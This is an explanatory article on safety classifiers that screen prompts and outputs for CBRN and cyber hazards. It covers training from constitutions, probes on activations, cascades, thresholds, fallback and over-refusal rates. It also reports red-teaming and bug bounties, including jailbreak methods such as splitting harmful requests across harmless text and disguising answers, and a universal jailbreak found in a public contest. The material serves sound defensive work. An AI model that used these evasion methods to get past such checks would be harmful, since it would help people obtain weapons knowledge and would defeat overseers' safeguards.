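# Classifiers that detect hazardous prompts and outputs, and the case for common standards

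## What is a safety classifier and where does it act?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal of science and engineering from their training text. Most of this knowledge is useful, but some of it could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore run separate automated systems alongside them. One such system, a safety classifier (classifier for short), scores the text passing through the service for hazardous content. When the score is high enough, the service intervenes, most often by stopping the answer.

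An input classifier checks only what the user sends, and an output classifier checks only what the model writes. An exchange classifier checks the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when the answer is hard to interpret on its own.

### Which hazards matter most

Websites have filtered insults and sexual images for decades, and AI companies do similar work. Classifiers for hazardous content instead target misuse that is rare but could do enormous harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, concentrates on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, that it plans against attacks that spread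 by themselves through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and intrusions into international finance that cost billions of dollars.

Cases of harassment or sexual content are common, one mistake usually hurts few people, and a company can learn from its errors as they occur. A single successful use of a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and there may be no earlier cases to learn from. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, followed this reasoning when it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology question. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected to frustrate legitimate users and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Developers worry about uplift, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as help towards serious harm that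 malicious users could not have found elsewhere, for instance through a search engine.

Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril, another of Anthropic's examples, came from work isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A classifier's input is the text of a request and perhaps some account history, and the same text could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone posing as one.

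### The path of a request

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what the values on a blood test mean, and another user asks for help producing a dangerous pathogen as a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to trace how their services handle both requests, though the two companies arrange the steps differently.

Both requests first go through an input check. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI scans all conversations in two stages. A fast classifier sorts messages by topic and sends those about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower, more careful one. The patient's question may well count as biology, in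 which case the fast classifier would send it to the second stage rather than block it.

The model itself responds next. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so the patient gets an explanation and the other user usually gets a refusal. When OpenAI tested this step separately from its classifiers, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology prompts and needlessly refused about 2% of the harmless ones.

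Suppose the second user has disguised the request well enough for the model to begin answering. Chatbots display their answers piece by piece, which gives the service time to act. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Very small classifiers of this kind are called probes. If the pattern of activations suggests that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system stops sending text while the second-stage classifier examines the answer, then either resumes or blocks it. OpenAI calls this second classifier a safety reasoner. It is a language model trained to match answers to a list of threats and block the high-risk ones. Anthropic also stops some answers midway, after the user has already seen the beginning.

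Review continues after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) shows why this is needed, because a user may collect the parts of a weapons project one at a time without any single prompt setting off a filter. Monitoring an account over weeks can reveal the pattern, but it can also flag ordinary research by mistake, and it requires the company to keep and inspect what people write.

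A patient asking about a blood test won't notice the classifier if it lets the question through. How often that happens depends on where the developer sets the boundary for what gets flagged. Until August 2026, such a question had a good chance of triggering the biology classifier on Fable 5. Anthropic then changed the boundary and listed interpreting lab results among the uses that should now pass far more often.

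### How a classifier differs from a trained refusal

A safety classifier acts on the text going into and out of a model and leaves the model itself unchanged. To train a model to refuse requests, by contrast, developers show it examples of requests to decline, or reward it for declining them, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum calls trained refusal a model-level safeguard and a classifier a system-level one.

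Anthropic's products show the separation between a model and its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders. It repeated this arrangement with their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models. A programmer who builds on Fable 5 sees nearly the same result whether the model declines a request or a classifier blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both are labelled "refusal", and another field identifies the classifier responsible for a block.

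Developers want both trained refusals and classifiers because each can fail. The main threat to trained refusals is the jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place. A model that declines a direct request may therefore comply with a disguised one. OpenAI tested its models, without their classifiers, on adversarial prompts about high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. The low figure exaggerates the older model's weakness, since OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. Even so, about 3% of the prompts succeeded against Astra, and an attacker can try more than once. Training a model to refuse more also makes it start to decline ordinary medical questions.

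Classifiers can miss a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts, and they also block some legitimate science. Two layers of defense work better than one if they fail on different attacks. If each layer misses one attack in a hundred and the misses are independent, both will miss about one in ten thousand, but the second layer adds nothing if the same prompts defeat both. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Attackers look for methods that defeat every layer at once.

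An attacker's most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, which works on most hazardous requests in a domain without fresh effort each time. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that a weapon-maker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A universal jailbreak would provide that help. Developers search for such jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a safeguard with the developer's permission to find its weaknesses. Before Fable 5 launched, outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours red-teaming it in a programme that paid for discoveries, and Anthropic reports that they found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. OpenAI and Anthropic both think it likely that some universal jailbreaks will always exist, and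 aim to make them slow and expensive to find.

A classifier is also easier to change than the model it protects. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution, the written policy on what to block and allow, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions went to a weaker model about 85% less often, and the change did not require a new version of Fable 5. A developer can also apply different limits to different users. OpenAI uses its classifiers to withhold some dual-use help that the model itself would give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. It relaxes some of these limits for organisations in its trusted access programmes, which check who the users are and what they work on.

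### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many classifiers score how likely a text is to be hazardous, from 0 to 1. The developer chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags a text that scores 0.8 but not one that scores 0.6. The classifier can correctly flag a hazardous text, miss one, wrongly flag a harmless text, or correctly let one through.

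| | The classifier flags the text | The classifier does not flag the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous text** | True positive: the weapons request stops here | False negative: the weapons request goes through |
| **Harmless text** | False positive: the patient gets no answer, or a weaker model's | True negative: the patient gets the full answer |

Recall is the share of hazardous items that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags 190 of 200 hazardous texts has a recall of 95%. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise recall, but it also flags more harmless texts. The developer can set the threshold anywhere, but raising recall without flagging more harmless texts requires a classifier that better separates the two groups. Precision, the share of flagged items that are hazardous, also depends on how rare hazardous items are.

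Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of requests that its classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company also judges errors by its own policy, which can make the error rate look lower. For example, the Fable 5 classifier is supposed to block dual-use virology, so when it blocks a vaccine researcher's question on that subject, it has worked as intended, though the researcher might call the block a false positive.

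### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a flagged request is to block the answer, but Anthropic more often passes the request to a weaker model, a step it calls fallback. A flagged biology question to Fable 5 now goes to Opus 5, which Anthropic judges less able to help a malicious user, and the user sees a notice of the switch. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Developers can tolerate more false positives with fallback because a user with a harmless question still gets a competent answer. Fallback suits hazards that only the strongest model creates. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 blocks a request outright when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning, which could help train a competing model.

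Other responses concern the account. A service can log flagged conversations and send some to human reviewers. Reviewers handle ambiguous cases better, but they are slow, and review lets strangers read private conversations. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite its owner to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban it. The company concedes that acting against whole accounts is imprecise in a dual-use field. A business that serves many customers through one account can attach an identifier to each customer's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the rest. In egregious cases the company may notify the police, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

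The Frontier Model Forum also lists an experimental measure in which the service would secretly slow its answers or make them worse, so that a malicious user wastes time without knowing why. If the classifier flagged a legitimate researcher by mistake, the same measure could give them bad information that they had no reason to doubt.

### Models that people run themselves

All of these steps require the request to pass through the developer's service. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on other computers without the developer's classifiers, which limits what a common standard for classifiers could achieve. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples sometimes undid them. Meta and Google offer guard models, which are classifiers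 that others can run alongside their own models. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can add one, but a person who wants hazardous answers has no reason to.

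## How is a classifier trained to recognise hazardous content?

Developers train guard models, and the classifiers they run on their own services, on labelled examples. They label texts as hazardous or harmless, then adjust a model until its scores match the labels. Insults and spam are easy to gather because people post them every day, but requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare. Some developers therefore now write a policy on what counts as hazardous first, then have a language model produce the examples.

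### Earlier classifiers

OpenAI's moderation classifiers, which other companies can use to screen text, are trained with an older method. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of such classifiers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand under a fixed policy. The classifier learns the rules from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones, without being shown the policy. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but gathering the examples takes time, and developers must retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

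In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to work as a classifier. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Llama Guard takes a list of risk categories and a prompt or an answer, then writes a verdict. Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and several other guard models share this basic design. Most of them cover broad categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm.

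At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took on a narrower and harder task in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which was to keep detailed weapons knowledge from people who work hard to extract it. They generated most of their training data from a constitution. Anthropic still trains classifiers this way, which is why it could move the boundary for Fable 5's biology questions by rewriting a constitution.

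### Writing the policy

The team published the constitution for one of its classifiers, which covers chemical weapons. Its short section on harmful content lists acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled group, and getting around the controls on buying them.

The harmless half is much longer. It lists about forty kinds of ordinary chemistry, from cooking and cosmetics to fireworks and wastewater, and includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an identity card, which the classifier should let through because its only subject is chemical weapons. Other entries use words from the harmful half with a different meaning, such as purifying natural gas or building a release system for a computer program.

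Suppose a developer writes a rule about household chemicals that blocks help with making harmful fumes on purpose but allows advice on using and storing cleaning products safely. To train a classifier to apply this rule, the developer needs examples of both blocked and allowed content.

| Kind of example | What the user wants | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Help making fumes from cleaning products to drive out a neighbour | Block |
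| Harmless look-alike | Advice on which cleaning products to store apart, and what to do after mixing two by accident | Allow |
| Borderline | An estimate of how strong the fumes from a certain mixture would become in a closed room, with no reason given | Unclear under the rule as written |

The first two requests involve the same products and fumes and differ only in purpose. The third could come from a worried parent or from the person with the grudge against a neighbour. The developer has to settle the third case by adding to the rule, for example by allowing warnings about the danger but blocking quantities. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including short examples from both sides of the boundary, avoiding words such as "usually", and sending ambiguous cases to a human reviewer.

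### Generating the examples

An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write the harmful examples, so Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to assist with any request. The model wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off topic. A second language model filtered out these responses, because a refusal labelled "harmful" would make the classifier worse.

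The team then made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. A disguised request keeps the label of the original because its meaning stays the same. Using more kinds of alteration generally helped the classifiers catch attacks without raising false positives. More training data and larger classifiers also helped.

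For its first prototype, the team also had a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. It did not use this method for the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were so close to the forbidden categories that their labels were unreliable. Outside contractors supplied ordinary requests, so Anthropic did not need to train on its customers' conversations.

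Synthetic text tends to be tidier and more explicit than what people type, so a classifier trained on it may learn the generator's style instead of the hazard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from Astroware AI, describes one remedy. For each new example, the developers retrieved a real prompt from a public dataset and had the generator copy its length and tone.

### Harmless examples that look hazardous

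If every training text that mentions bleach is labelled "harmful", a classifier can score well by reacting to the word. It will then block people who only want to know how to clean a bathroom with bleach. Adding harmless texts that mention bleach to the training data makes that shortcut fail.

Harmless examples also help a classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues retrained theirs without the examples from the harmless half of the constitution, keeping only the general pool of ordinary requests, and found that including those examples had made the classifier more than 40% better at catching attacks. This is probably because the examples teach the classifier to give harmless texts lower scores, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without adding false positives.

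HaloGuard's developers divided their constitution into 2,940 subcategories and gave each harmful one a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as history, law or forensic work. When they wrapped harmful requests in role-play or unusual formatting, they did the same to harmless ones, so that the classifier would not treat the wrapping alone as a sign of danger. Of about 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless look-alikes and 17% are everyday requests. The developers kept each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets, because a classifier trained on one member of a pair could recognise the topic of the other in the test.

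Training data also needs both harmful and harmless examples in each language. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier came to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Translating the harmless examples too reduced the problem, but the smaller of the two released models still flags 69% of safe prompts in Indian languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model, with five times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), lowers these figures only to 61% and 53%. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the failure to a shortage of training data in those languages, which arose partly because the models used to translate harmful examples often refused.

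### Fine-tuning and setting the threshold

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned one language model as an input classifier and another as an output classifier. The input classifier receives the request in a fixed template with the question of whether it is harmful, and its score comes from the probability it assigns to the answer "harmful". The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is still generating its response, so it produces a new score after every token, the word or piece of a word that the chatbot adds at each step.

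In training, each of those scores has the same target, which is the label of the complete answer. After the first few words of a dangerous recipe, the right score is therefore already high, even though nothing dangerous has appeared yet. In use, a single score above the threshold stops the answer for good, and lower scores later on cannot undo the decision. To match this, the team gradually replaced the current score with the highest one so far during training:

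training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using the highest score from the beginning could make training unstable, because each correction would then act on only one token.

The starting model also matters. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a model that had only been through its first round of training on text than from one that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless. They suspect that the harmless model carries over what it learned to refuse. It might treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, for instance, when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

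The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. It measured false positives mainly on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In conversations with several turns, the classifiers could raise the share of harmless requests blocked by at most 0.5 percentage points. For single questions the limit was 5%, and the team set a similar limit on a benchmark of harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse.

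### What the tests measured

The published results come from more than one system. Anthropic first built a prototype covering CBRN weapons in general and invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

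None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards, and nine reports met this standard on more than six questions. When the team required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, until the team found that a fault in the software around the classifier had let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

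The prototype was also far too strict for a commercial product. It refused about 44% of the requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and a system that refuses so many requests will stop many attacks for that reason alone. The payment rules may also have made it look stronger than it was, since participants were paid for answers with half the detail of a full answer and had little reason to push further.

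With only its trained refusals, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of the participants' prompts. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because many participants had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer useful.

Sharma and colleagues used a calculation to show why incomplete answers might still protect the public. Suppose a weapons project has 50 steps, and a user with full answers completes each step 95% of the time. The whole project then succeeds about 8% of the time. Now suppose the classifiers allow full answers for 60% of steps and partial answers for the rest, and that a user with a partial answer completes the step half the time. The average chance of completing a step falls to 77%, and the chance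 of completing all 50 falls to about two in a million. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a user could ask follow-up questions to correct a mistake, and a universal jailbreak would give the user full answers for every step.

The best-known figures come from a later system that used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. All the prompts targeted ten chosen questions, and the team had kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The percentages are therefore success rates for a set of strong attacks, not the chance that a particular user will succeed. The system also refused over 95%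 of attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. In about 1% of attacks, the output classifier intervened only after harmful information had appeared.

The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Most people rarely ask about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked a larger share of requests from those who do. In 1,000 conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark and 26% of those in a graduate-level set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

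The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. The team estimated this from Anthropic's published prices and the average length of real conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how long users wait. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more efficient system that uses exchange classifiers and probes.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude protected by its chemical-weapons classifiers. Participants had to get past eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another entry to be borderline.

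The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. Even so, a low average success rate did not prevent a universal jailbreak, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and reuse one that works.

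### Other ways to build a classifier

Most open guard models are generative, like Llama Guard. They write "safe" or "unsafe" one token at a time, often followed by a category, and many have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a slow way to choose from a short list of labels. Their own model, GLiGuard, is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that reads the whole text at once and scores all the labels together. On the same hardware, it checked a short text in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 426. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard still overreacts to harmless texts containing alarming words.

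HaloGuard is also generative but smaller, with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. It checks only requests, so it cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. A developer who wants to change its policy must generate new examples and retrain it. Training is fairly quick. The smaller model took eight hours on two high-end graphics processors, and the larger one took 31.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a developer's policy as input each time it runs, along with the text to check, and reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. Anyone can change the policy by editing a document, which OpenAI suggests in its user guide keeping to about 400 to 600 tokens. The two versions of the model have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, so running them on every message takes a lot of computing. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, the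 safety reasoner, to check suspicious answers in ChatGPT. In some launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing.

| Type of classifier | Running cost | Changing the policy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative guard model, such as Llama Guard | Moderate to high | Usually requires retraining, because the definitions are built in | A verdict, often with a category |
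| Small encoder, such as GLiGuard | Very low | Users can choose among the categories it learned; new ones may need training | Labels and scores |
| Guard model trained from a constitution, such as HaloGuard | Low | Requires new examples and retraining | A verdict and the relevant policy category |
| Model that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | High | Requires only an edit to the text | Written reasons |

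Written reasons help a reviewer see which rule a model applied and why it might have misread a case, but they are not always reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content or depart from the policy it was given. In a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as wrong if any label was wrong, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right 46% of the time and OpenAI's internal safety reasoner 52%.

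For a complex risk with a settled policy, a dedicated classifier may still be the better choice. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues compared their smaller, specially trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to look for chemical-weapons content. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, blocked fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run. Reading the policy at run time is most useful when the rules are still changing. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict rules, then revises them as it learns how people use the model, and it can revise a written policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

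## How can every conversation be screened quickly and cheaply?

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added almost a quarter to the computing cost of running Claude, and the company would pay that on every conversation, although almost none of them concern weapons. A classifier must also check the answer as fast as it appears on the screen, because if it flags a dangerous passage ten seconds late, the user has already read it. Larger, more accurate classifiers need more time and computing for each message.

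*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes how Anthropic made its classifiers run on far less compute. The team rebuilt the 2025 design to cover CBRN weapons in general, then developed three successors and paid red-teamers to attack each system.

### Why separate checks on questions and answers failed

In the 2025 design, the input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer. Red-teamers exploited this. Some split a harmful request into pieces spread through a longer, harmless-looking text, so that no passage looked dangerous by itself. Others got the model to disguise its answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question.

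These disguises also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A weapon-maker who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would gain little from a model this inaccurate. But the gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

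### Checking the answer together with the question

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the user's message, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, each time taking the whole conversation into account. The service stores its computations on the earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them for every batch. The change required no new training method. The team ran an input classifier, fine-tuned from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the answers as well.

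Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. A language model graded the answers by the standard of the 2025 bug bounty, which required half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the rebuilt 2025 design over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, which is about half the rate. Four of the 13 attacks on the 2025 design worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

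The old output classifier was smaller than Haiku. Checking every answer with a Haiku-sized classifier made the new system 50% more expensive to run than the old one.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

The team's next system was a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to stop the answer. The developer can set the small classifier's threshold low because flagging a harmless exchange only triggers a second check.

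Anthropic fine-tuned the larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a model about a third of that size for the smaller one. It set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. At that threshold, about 10% of ordinary traffic went on to the larger classifier. If the small classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the larger one uses three, then for every 1,000 exchanges the small classifier uses 1,000 units and the larger one, which checks only 100 of them, uses 300. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

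The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the old exchange classifier, but much of the saving didn't come from having two stages. Replacing the old exchange classifier with the newer, better-optimised one would by itself have cut compute to a third.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade over 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. In a cascade, the service stops an answer only when both classifiers flag it, so an attack has to get past only one of them. The low threshold on the small classifier is meant to limit this risk.

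### Using the model's own activations

Since the small classifier accounted for most of the computation used for screening, the team looked for one that needed less. A probe reuses the activations that the protected model has already computed for each token at each layer, which often carry information about whether the text is harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that a simple probe could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model, with almost no extra computation.

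At each token, Anthropic's probe gathers the activations from every layer into one long list, ψ. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight from a second list, W, adds up the results, and adds a constant, b:

raw score: z = Wᵀψ + b

probability of harm: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any raw score into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 0.98, and a score of −4 becomes 0.02. Training the probe finds good values for W and b and leaves the language model unchanged. In the team's tests, about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer.

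Suppose a model has 60 layers that each produce 5,000 activations per token. The probe multiplies each of these 300,000 activations by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 600,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters has to process the text from scratch. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8 billion operations per token, which is about 13,000 times as many.

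A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new one for each model. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which a business that uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet does not have.

### How the probe learns to ignore harmless openings

The probe scores every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same paragraph about how farmers use pesticides, then one continues with advice on storing them and the other turns to nerve agents. Under ordinary training, the shared paragraph would count as harmless in the first conversation and harmful in the second, so the probe would learn to give it a score of about 0.5. The paragraph is harmless in both, so the probe should score it low and give high scores only once the conversation turns to nerve agents.

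Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

averaged score: z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4, the average is −3.25, so an isolated spike doesn't stop the answer. Averages over much shorter or longer stretches caught fewer attacks. In live use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with a running average in which older tokens count for less, because the service then has to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

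The team also changed how much each token counts in training. Training works by measuring the probe's error at each token, called the loss, and adjusting W and b to reduce it. Instead of counting all tokens equally, the team gave the most weight to those with the highest scores:

weight of token t = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all tokens)

total loss = the sum over all tokens of weight × loss at that token

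The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Anthropic set it to 1. The table shows the effect on an exchange with only three scores. The loss at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label.

| Point in the exchange | Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
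| Opening | −4 | 0.03% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0 | 1.8% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| End | 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.03** | **3.96** |

If the exchange is harmful, the low score on its opening doesn't match the label and produces a loss of 4.02. With equal weights, the average loss would be 1.58, and training would push the opening's score up. Under the new weighting, the average is 0.03, so training barely changes the opening's score. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end gets nearly all the weight and a heavy penalty. This weighting suits a live service, where a single high score is enough to stop an answer.

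Each change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The combination also did better than the 2025 training method, which gradually shifted from the current score to the highest score so far.

### The combined system

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier and beat the smaller classifier from the cascade. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. That would be a serious fault if the probe blocked answers by itself, but it matters less when a flag only triggers a second check.

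The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. Their scores on the recorded attacks were less alike than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that they tend to fail on different attacks. The results may slightly overstate the benefit of combining them, because the team chose how to weight the two scores using the same attacks it reported results on. Equal weights worked almost as well.

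In the final system, which Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange during the answer. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier checks the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a raw score of 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41. If the classifier gives 2 instead, the final score is 1.45 and the probability is 0.81.

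In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the existing system without affecting users. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe sent about 5,500 to the Haiku classifier, and the system marked about 50 for refusal.

| System | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Real queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
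| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

The cost column compares the classifier systems with one another, not with the model they protect. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the Haiku classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it protects.

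The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073% of live queries in its first week, far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the systems and the measurements both differed. The team set the rebuilt system's thresholds so that it refused only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a stricter limit than the original's. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals rather than the total share refused, and the sample was small enough that chance could have changed it considerably.

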